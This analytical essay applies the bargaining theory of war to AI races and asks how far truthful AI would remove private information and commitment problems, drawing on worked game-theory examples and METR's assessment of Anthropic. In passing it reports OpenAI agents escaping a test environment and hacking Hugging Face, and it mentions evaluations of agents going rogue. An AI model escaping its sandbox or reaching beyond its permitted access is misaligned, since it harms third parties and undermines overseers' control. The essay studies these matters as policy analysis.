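# Bargaining Failure in AI Races: What Truthful AI Would and Would Not Solve

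## Why would rivals race if both would rather not?

The bargaining theory of war, a branch of international relations, treats a war as a failed negotiation. Two states that both want a province, say, or control of a strait can fight over it or divide it. Fighting takes lives and money whoever wins, so a division that roughly matched the likely result of the war would leave both states with more than the war would. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) put the puzzle of why states fight anyway in the form that political scientists still mostly use, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently borrowed it. Many of the people building the most powerful AI systems say openly that they are going too fast, but they keep going.

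### The inefficiency puzzle

Fearon set aside two common explanations for war. Leaders may be irrational, or they may benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden. He thought the second was very important in practice, but he wanted to know why two rational governments, each acting for its state as a whole, would ever choose to fight.

A settlement could give each side what it expects to gain from war without the losses, so the familiar explanation that both sides expect a net gain is not enough. The absence of a world government to stop states from fighting explains why they can go to war, but not why they would choose it over a less destructive settlement.

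In a simple model, states A and B dispute something worth 1, and a deal gives A a share x and B the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a deal to war if x is above p − cA, and B prefers one if x is below p + cB. The bargaining range is the set of deals between these two values, all of which both sides prefer to war.

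If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. Both sides would do better than war with any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from war. If A becomes stronger and p rises to 0.8, the range shifts to between 0.7 and 0.9 but does not close. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

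The result needs only modest assumptions. Each side must lose something by fighting, even if it wins. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it precisely. Neither side may prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it. Finally, it must be possible to divide the prize into shares of any size.

### Why deals fail

If such deals exist, something must keep rational states from finding them or trusting them. Fearon's first cause is that each side has private information, such as how good its weapons are or how much it would suffer before giving in, and an incentive to misrepresent it. In his example, two players can divide $100 or fight for it at a cost of $20 each. At even odds, a fight is worth $30 to each, so many splits would leave both better off. But if each is sure of winning, each holds out for $80, and no split can satisfy both.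 Ignorance alone cannot explain the failure, because the two could share what they know and find a deal. But a state that looks stronger or more stubborn gets better terms, so a weak state has reason to make the same boasts as a strong one. A strong state, meanwhile, may have to keep quiet about plans that work only if they are secret. Neither side can then rely on what the other says, and a side that cannot tell what its rival would accept may rationally demand too much.

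The second cause is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later gain by breaking the deal and both know it. This problem can arise even when both sides are fully informed and understand each other's motives, because the distrust comes from their situation. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. A power shift, meaning a change in relative strength that changes what each side can demand later, creates the same problem over time. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but nothing forces it to keep them once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight before then.

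Fearon allowed a third possibility, that some prizes seem impossible to divide, but gave it little weight. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, and a quarrel over which prince it should be set off the Franco-Prussian war. But most disputes involve many issues at once, and one state can pay another for the prize, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also share the chance of winning by drawing lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts among their families. Where states fail to use such solutions, Fearon suspected the cause was domestic politics more than the nature of the prize.

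### From war to the AI race

The parties to an AI race are states, chiefly the United States and China, and the few firms at the frontier. There is good evidence that people at these firms would rather not race. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. On 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

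The evidence about states is thinner. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) noted that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering and that President Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent is refusing to slow down alone, which is equally consistent with welcoming a joint slowdown and with opposing one. Public statements are also weak evidence because they are part of the bargaining. A government that badly wants a deal has reason to look indifferent. A firm may instead have reason to look keener on a slowdown than it is, and the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken state proposals for compulsory audits.

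In an AI race, several harmful outcomes take the place of war. The most obvious is unsafe speed, when developers build systems faster than they learn to control them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

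A race could also end in an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's games to a state about to gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer punish or constrain the leader. Rivals cannot tell whether the leader would use that lead to override their sovereignty, so they may start a preventive conflict.

Rivals can also race to delegate, with each side handing more decisions to AI because it fears losing to a rival that does so. The most immediate example is AI research. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states that are losing ground might find it attractive to automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. It also acknowledges that delegation could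 make decisions more rational. Delegation is a cost in the model's sense only where competition pushes it further than the parties would choose, though some writers fear that many such steps could add up to a "gradual disempowerment" of people.

A deal combines some agreed restraint with some division of what AI brings. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe a series of restraints that Amodei has proposed. From easiest to hardest, they are a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, and a limit on the overall pace of development. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. The division matters as much as the restraint. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With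 China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the model's terms, a pact can reduce the danger for everyone and still give B a share outside the bargaining range.

The same arithmetic applies here with one change. Let 1 be the benefits of advanced AI, and suppose that racing gives A a 60% chance of capturing them and B a 40% chance, but adds a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, so both would prefer a deal that gives A a share between 0.54 and 0.64 and B the rest. If the added risk is 30%, the range widens to 0.42 to 0.72. A greater danger should therefore make a deal easier to find, which makes it more puzzling that rivals would race. These figures are invented, but insiders do not regard the danger as small. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,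 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His estimate covers the whole risk, not just the part that racing adds.

### Where the analogy is loose

The prize in an AI race may be impossible to divide, because half of a decisive advantage would not be decisive. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's causes of war to a period of very rapid AI progress, also describes disputes of principle that are hard to split, such as when one side wants nobody to build powerful AI. The essay still agrees with Fearon that such disputes rarely drive wars, and it recommends deals that share power as well as material benefits, because many people want power for its own sake. A leader could promise to compensate everyone else, but the payments would fall due after it had become too powerful to punish for withholding them. The problem therefore starts to look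 like one of commitment, which is how the political scientist Robert Powell later classified indivisible stakes in general.

War and racing also differ in what happens if nobody acts. In Fearon's model, peace continues until someone attacks, whereas in an AI race the outcome both sides would rather avoid is already under way. Racing also comes in degrees, so a firm can cheat on a slowdown a little at a time. Analysts therefore often use simpler games. Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both are worse off if both defect than if neither does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also show restraint. The choice of game affects how much communication can help. Fearon thought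 communication should easily resolve a trust dilemma between two states, but in a prisoner's dilemma, even a fully believed statement that one side is holding back gives the other no reason to do the same. Nobody has measured the payoffs well enough to settle which game the United States and China are in.

Much of the harm may fall on people who take no part in the bargaining, but the costs cA and cB include only what the two decision-makers themselves feel. If racing costs two firms 0.02 each and the public a great deal more, then with p = 0.6 the bargaining range runs only from 0.58 to 0.62, and a small misjudgement on either side is enough to miss it. The public does seem to mind. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Deals can burden outsiders too, since a point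 in the bargaining range need only be good for the bargainers. In Huamani and Chan, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a handful of labs in one country agreeing on limits for the whole technology.

A government could enforce a pact between companies under its own law, whereas states have no higher authority to enforce theirs. Leicht and Singer list such enforcement among the things a slowdown would need, along with the removal of legal barriers to coordination. Antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, might currently stop companies from making the pact at all. Leicht and Singer also warn that if a single major developer defected, almost as much risk would remain as before. A model with two players cannot show this problem.

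Rivals may also disagree about p, the probability that one side would win, even when they have the same information. Fearon held that rational parties should then reach the same estimate, and he classed disagreement that comes from the complexity of the world as a limit on rationality. People who have read the same research on AI disagree widely about what it will do and how soon. Some bargaining failures in an AI race may therefore come from confusion, even if neither side hides anything or breaks a promise.

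### What truthful AI means

Governments and firms will increasingly use AI systems to assess their rivals, to report on themselves and perhaps to negotiate. Suppose those systems did not lie. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true, as any honest and undeluded system does. The argument about bargaining needs only something close to honesty, so here a truthful AI is one that does not state what it believes to be false.

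An AI negotiator that never lies may still fail to give the other side information it can rely on. If Beijing asks an American AI negotiator how capable its side's unreleased model is, the negotiator may not know. Its operators may have given it false figures, which it then repeats in good faith. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely passes on what her colleagues know to be untrue. They prefer a stricter standard, which requires statements to be true as well as sincere, partly because developers could exploit a standard that required only sincerity. The negotiator may also decline to answer, since a rule against falsehood almost never obliges a system to speak. Even if it answers correctly, Beijing still has to decide whether to believe it. Disclosure means revealing a fact in a form the other side can rely on, which requires some way to check both the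 system and what its owners told it. Evans and colleagues think it is very difficult to evaluate the honesty of an arbitrary AI system, though they also hope that truthful systems could one day serve as trusted third parties and broker deals.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that bargaining failures of Fearon's first kind stem from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not fix them by default. Honesty looks more promising because it bears directly on misrepresentation. The claim to test is therefore that AI systems that do not lie would remove private information as a cause of bargaining failure but leave commitment problems untouched. This may overstate the effect on private information, since silence and ignorance can protect a secret about as well as a lie can. It may also understate the effect on commitment, since a promise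 is partly a statement of intent, and a system that cannot lie about its intentions might make some promises easier to believe.

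## How does private information stop a deal?

The bargaining range can vanish even when rivals are less sure of themselves than the two players in Fearon's $100 example. It vanishes once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of fighting. If war costs each side 0.1, estimates of 0.6 and 0.65 are enough. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought wars usually begin with a disagreement of this kind.

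Blainey blamed such overconfidence on national moods and self-deception, whereas Fearon attributed it in rational governments to private information. But a rational government should treat its rival's confidence as evidence. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly keep disagreeing about the odds of an event. If B learns that A is sure of winning, B should suspect that A knows something B does not and lower its estimate of its own chances. The disagreement can last only if B cannot tell whether A's confidence is real, so Fearon's explanation also needs the incentive to misrepresent.

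### B's gamble

Suppose only A knows whether it is strong or weak. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.7 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one. B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war. A accepts an offer that exactly matches what it would get by fighting.

B need only consider two offers, 0.3 and 0.7. Both types of A would accept 0.7, but only a weak A would accept 0.3. With an offer between the two, B would give up more than 0.3 and a strong A would still reject it.

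| | B offers A 0.7 | B offers A 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong | Deal: A gets 0.7, B gets 0.3 | War: A expects 0.7, B expects 0.1 |
| A is weak | Deal: A gets 0.7, B gets 0.3 | Deal: A gets 0.3, B gets 0.7 |

Let q be the probability B assigns to A being strong. The generous offer leaves B with 0.3 for certain. The low offer leaves B with 0.7 − 0.6q on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 2/3. At q = 1/2, the low offer gives B 0.4 on average, so B makes it, and war follows half the time. Each war destroys 0.2 of the prize, so the two sides together lose 0.1 on average.

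B knowingly takes a reasonable risk, because a weak A would accept much less. B also bears the whole loss, since A gets the same payoff whether or not B knows its type. If B knew, it would offer 0.7 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one, keep 0.5 on average and never fight.

A costlier war makes B more careful. The threshold of 2/3 is the gap between A's two possible strengths (0.4) divided by the sum of that gap and both sides' war costs (0.6). If war cost each side 0.2, the threshold would fall to 1/2, but B would still gamble if it put the chance of a strong A below that. Greater danger widens the bargaining range, but B still doesn't know where the range lies.

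### Cheap talk and costly signals

A could try telling B the truth. Suppose B believed whatever A said. A strong A would say that it was strong, and B would offer 0.7. A weak A would say the same, because the claim would raise its share from 0.3 to 0.7. B can work this out, so it ignores the claim even when it is true, still thinks A is as likely to be weak as strong, and offers 0.3. If a weak A had no reason to lie, B could learn A's strength by asking.

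Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning that messages are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still convey something if the two parties want roughly the same outcome. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much. In the standard model, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and a listener tries to match it, but the adviser wants the listener to aim a little too high. If the adviser wants the listener to overshoot by 1/20, the most informative conversation possible has only three messages, which amount to "below 2/15", "between 2/15 and 7/15" and "above 7/15". The top message is the vaguest because the adviser is tempted to make high claims. Once the desired overshoot reaches 1/4, the listener learns nothing. Rivals in an AI race might therefore be able to tell each other roughly how dangerous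 a technique is, since neither wants a disaster, but learn very little from each other's claims about who is ahead.

A costly signal is an action that convinces B that A is strong because a weak A would lose too much by imitating it. In the final-offer game, a strong A has no reason to send one, since B never offers it more than the 0.7 it could get by fighting. Suppose instead that once B knows A's type, the two sides evenly split the 0.2 they save by not fighting. A strong A then gets 0.8 and a weak A gets 0.4. A strong A would give up as much as 0.1 to prove its strength, but a weak A would give up as much as 0.4 to pass for strong. If a display takes the same amount from both types, it cannot separate them, because a weak A would be willing to make any display that a strong A would. The display has to take less than 0.1 from a strong A and more than 0.4 from a weak A. A large military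 exercise might do this if only a well-trained army could stage it cheaply.

Signals that fit such narrow limits are hard to find, so states may resort to actions that are convincing because they are dangerous. Fearon argued that leaders may be unable to clarify their power or resolve "without generating a real risk of war". In the final-offer game, A can prove that it is strong only by fighting, which is too late to prevent the war.

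A strong side may also prefer to hide its strength, which it can do without lying. Suppose a strong A's 0.8 chance of winning depends on a surprise plan, and B could cut that chance to 0.6 by preparing for it. Revealing the plan would reduce what A could get by fighting from 0.7 to 0.5, and B would then offer only 0.5. A does better to keep quiet, turn down B's offer of 0.3 and fight. Similarly, a state that has found a flaw in its rival's computer networks can't prove it without prompting the rival to repair the flaw. Revealing a discovery about how to train AI models is even more dangerous, since the rival could copy it. A leader may also fear that news of its progress would spur its rivals on.

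### When firms bargain

Private information can stop firms from trading even though they can usually rely on courts to enforce their contracts. Suppose one AI company has a good tool for monitoring its agents and another would like to license it. The buyer would gain v from the licence and the owner would lose c, mostly in competitive advantage, and each company knows only its own figure. They should trade whenever v is greater than c. But the buyer has reason to understate v and the owner to overstate c, so some worthwhile deals will fall through.

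Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can fully prevent this. Their theorem applies when the possible values of v and c overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. It also assumes that either party may walk away and that no outsider puts in money. A procedure could remove the buyer's reason to understate v by charging it only c, whatever it says about v, and remove the owner's reason to overstate c by paying it v. But then the owner receives v − c more than the buyer pays. That difference is the entire gain from the sale, and somebody else has to supply it. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any other procedure that fully solved the problem would also need outside money.

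If v and c are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure completes a sale only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Seven in sixteen worthwhile sales then fail. These sales have the least to gain, so the companies lose only about 16% of the total benefit.

The war example has a similar limit. Any arrangement that guarantees peace must give both types of A the same share, because a weak A would otherwise claim to be whichever type got more. That share must be at least 0.7, or a strong A will fight, so B gets at most 0.3. B expects 0.5 − 0.4q from going to war. When q is below 1/2, this is more than 0.3, so B would rather fight than accept any arrangement that guarantees peace. When q is between 1/2 and 2/3, a mediator could keep the peace by proposing a share of 0.7 for A as the only alternative to war. War happens in that range only because B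 controls the offer and prefers to risk a lower one.

The theorem does not apply where everyone already knows that a trade is worthwhile. If both companies knew that v was above 0.6 and c was below 0.4, a fixed price of 0.5 would suit them both, and neither would need to reveal anything. AI companies might find it easier to agree on a flat rule, such as the same tests for every model before release, than on terms that depend on what each company reports about itself. They would all still need to be confident that the rule was worth having.

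### What AI rivals keep private

In the war example, A hides only one fact, whereas AI companies and governments hide several. One is capability, since a company's best models may be unreleased. Another is compute, meaning how much processing power a company has and how it divides that power between training, experiments and safety work. Outsiders also know little about safety margins, meaning how close a system has come to escaping control or how much testing its developer skipped. The last is each side's appetite for risk, meaning how large a chance of disaster it would accept rather than come second. This corresponds to resolve in Fearon's theory, because a side that minds disaster less has less to lose by racing and can hold out for a larger share.

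An outsider could in principle inspect records of capability and compute, but few records show how much risk leaders will accept. Leaders may not know this themselves until a crisis forces them to choose.

These rivals also do not always exaggerate in the same direction. A company may want investors to think that its research is moving fast, regulators to think that it is under control, and competitors to know nothing about it. B could correct for A's exaggeration if A always overstated its strength by the same amount, but not if B does not know which audience A had in mind.

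### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, outsiders got an unusually close look at this kind of information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The material Anthropic shared included training metrics, compute use, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR spent more than eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

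METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published evidence came mainly from an index combining many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

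Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the copying problem, because if the redacted material shows how to do research faster, Anthropic cannot prove how fast its research is without helping its competitors catch up.

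The redacted report leaves a rival with a wide range of possibilities. A company proposing a one-year pause would be asking Anthropic to give up between 1.3 and 3 years of progress at the old pace, and Anthropic would want very different terms at the two ends of that range. Outsiders can try to infer what is missing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. She reasoned that better algorithms are only one source of progress alongside compute, so researchers would have to find them perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so their own work would have to go four to nine times as fast. Because new ideas get harder to find, she settled on about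 ten times, which she called very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. If Anthropic had disclosed everything, the range would have narrowed, but probably not to a single number.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August the company wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the true figure might be 1.97. The public wording may well have been sincere, but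 it left readers knowing less than the company did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The reaction to METR's findings also fits the theory of cheap talk. Mowshowitz pointed out that people inside the companies had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up, yet many outsiders changed their minds only after METR's report. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders may have discounted the insiders' warnings because the companies profit from seeming powerful, though some may just have found the public data unconvincing. METR had less reason to exaggerate, but it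 is not fully independent. It relies on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could put future access at risk.

Companies may guard facts about speed more closely than facts about danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic has been less open about some matters that bear on safety. During the autumn assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

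British MPs asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, though she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the relevant House of Commons committee, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

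## How much private information would truthful AI remove?

On the most hopeful view, truthful AI would remove nearly all private information. This view rests on a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. A seller who cannot lie but can stay silent may still end up telling buyers everything. A truthful AI also cannot lie but can stay silent.

### How silence gives a seller away

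Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. He may put anything true on the label, however vague, or leave it blank. Suppose he writes "at least six". If the box held seven, he could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they take a blank label to mean an empty box. Buyers will pay only for the fewest apples the label allows, so the seller does best to print the real number.

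In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each of them, but he cannot misreport any. If reporting takes no money or effort and the customer can tell when he is withholding something, the customer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, and the salesman does best to report everything. Milgrom calls the customer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

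The argument carries over to rivals. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and B thinks each equally likely. The two sides settle on a share for A equal to B's best estimate of that chance. If A kept quiet whatever its strength, B's estimate would be the average, 0.6. So if A's chance is 0.7 or 0.8, it does better by having its AI state the true figure. B knows this, so if A stays silent, B infers that the chance is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and lowers its estimate to 0.5. A then does better by disclosing a chance of 0.6 as well. Once B expects that, its estimate for a silent A falls to 0.45, and A has a reason to disclose 0.5 too. That leaves only 0.4, which B can infer from A's silence. Economists call this unraveling.

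A truthful AI can stay silent, but unraveling makes this seem much less serious. A strong A has reason to disclose its strength, so others infer weakness from silence. This requires only that a weak A can no longer repeat whatever a strong A would say. Honesty would also weaken the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found in trade between firms, since their theorem depends on each side being able to misstate what the deal is worth to it.

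An honest AI has an advantage over a label on a box because B can ask it follow-up questions. If A's AI reports three flattering test results, B can ask whether there were any others. The AI can answer no only if it believes there were none, and refusing to answer would make B suspicious.

### Where the argument breaks down

According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the informed side always has the information and the other side knows that it does. The second is that disclosure costs nothing. B must also know that the AI is honest. If B doubts this, the AI's claims are cheap talk again, even if they are true.

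An AI may not know the answer. Take the earlier case in which A is equally likely to be strong or weak, B gambles on a low offer, and war follows half the time. Suppose a strong A's AI can confirm its strength four times in five, and otherwise lacks the data or cannot interpret them. Every weak A is then silent, and so is one strong A in five. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management show how a buyer should interpret silence when the seller may be ignorant, and the same calculation gives a silent A a 1/6 chance of being strong. That is too low for B to make the generous offer, so B makes the low one, and a strong A whose AI could not confirm its strength goes to war. Truthful AI has still cut the chance of war by four-fifths, from one in two to one in ten. The remaining wars involve strong sides that would have proved their strength if they could. Honest ignorance could be more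 common among AI companies, given that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence they showed METR.

An owner can also forbid its AI to discuss the subject. A ban alone does not stop unraveling, because B can reason that a strong A would have lifted it. The ban hides information only if B believes that A would have imposed it regardless of its strength. Armies, for example, classify their strengths as well as their weaknesses, and a company that refuses all questions about unreleased models reveals nothing about a particular model by refusing to discuss it. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's report, that the evidence could help competitors, is likewise not an admission of weakness.

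Disclosure also depends on whether it is clear which answer counts as good news. Every apple seller would like buyers to think his box is full, but a firm that does not know what its audience wants to hear may prefer to say nothing (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018). *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a more general result by Hagenbach and colleagues. Suppose we draw an arrow from each type to every type it would like to pass for. If the arrows never form a loop, full disclosure is guaranteed. AI rivals could easily form a loop, because a lab that is behind may want to pass for the leader to get better terms, while the leader may want to pass for a laggard so that its rivals do not speed up. When B hears nothing, it cannot tell whether the silent lab is ahead or behind.

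Even a strong A may gain little by proving its strength. In the example with five strengths, the two sides shared what they saved by avoiding war. If B instead makes a final offer, B keeps all the savings. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of case, in which the informed side would rather not have the other side know everything, because the other side would then offer as little as it could.

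A might do better with an AI that is honest but imprecise. Suppose the AI reports only whether A has passed a test that every strong A passes and slightly fewer than half of weak ones do. After a pass, B puts the chance that A is strong just above 2/3, which is enough for it to offer 0.7. An A that fails must be weak, and it accepts 0.3. War is avoided even though B often still doesn't know whether A is strong. A now gets about 0.6 on average, up from 0.5, and B gets about 0.4, as it did when it gambled. Zhang, an economist at the University of Colorado, and co-authors found something similar for trade: when the other party has the power to set terms, an informed party does best to disclose part of what it knows, and the trade then goes through. Peace may therefore require less disclosure than the unraveling argument would produce, if somebody designs the right test.

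Resolve is harder for an AI to verify than any of this, because there are few records of it. The AI can only repeat what the president has told it, and she has a strong incentive to say that she will never back down. She may even believe it until a crisis comes. An honest report of resolve can also become outdated suddenly, for example after an election or a laboratory accident.

### When the proof exposes a weakness

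Even if A's AI knows the answer, has permission to give it and would be believable, A may still withhold it, as it did with its surprise plan, because the answer would help B win.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes most failures to limit arms to the military information that inspections reveal. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see the base's defences, the condition of other weapons and the habits of the people in charge. A deal therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but do not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

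These requirements can clash, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability t. The inspected state gains 0.2 if it cheats and is missed, and loses 0.3 if it is caught, so it complies only if t is above 0.4. The deal is worth 0.6 to the inspecting state. Attacking would be worth 0.4 without inspections, but inspections raise this to 0.4 + 0.3t, so the inspecting state keeps the deal only if t is below 2/3. Any t between 0.4 and 2/3 therefore satisfies both sides. If inspections reveal twice as much, attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.6t, and the inspecting state keeps the deal only if t is below 1/3, so no t satisfies both sides. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

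Their most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction concerned places such as Saddam's palaces and the facilities of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Unraveling depends on this inference, which was wrong here because Iraq had another reason to refuse, namely Saddam's safety. The misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

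An honest AI might have helped, if it had known all about Iraq's weapons and Washington had trusted it. It could have answered the question about weapons without revealing where Saddam slept. Negotiators have already used a cruder device of this sort. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants. American officials later devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

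Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the same job, seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor and be confident that the rival had not infiltrated it. An AI monitor that never lied would partly meet these conditions. But it might still reveal more than compliance, and a spy who broke into it could get truthful answers to questions it was never meant to answer.

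AI development also looks difficult to inspect. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships by treaty without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could count the ships in the dockyards. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because factories that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. A data centre can serve ordinary customers one day and train a dangerous model the next, so inspectors would have to look closely at what its chips were doing. This would show them the training methods that a company most wants to keep from its competitors.

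In all these cases a commitment problem keeps the information private. The inspected state would allow inspection if the inspecting state could make a binding promise not to exploit what it saw, but it can't. Honesty can therefore fail to remove private information, which makes Fearon's two causes harder to separate than the claim about truthful AI assumes.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

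DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, asked what rivals could achieve if they could make such promises. In their example, put here in terms of A and B, A has a weak point in one of two places. B would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it attacks neither unless it knows where the weak point is. Inspectors who came to measure A's strength would also find the weak point. If A is strong and let them in, B would offer it 0.7, the same as A expects from war, and then launch the surprise attack as well. So A keeps the inspectors out, B gambles on the low offer, and they fight.

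If A could prove its strength without showing its weak point, it would do so, and unraveling would resume. But it is sometimes hard to prove one fact without revealing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of an AI system that can prove something about itself only by sharing all of its neural network's parameters, which might let a rival find ways to exploit it.

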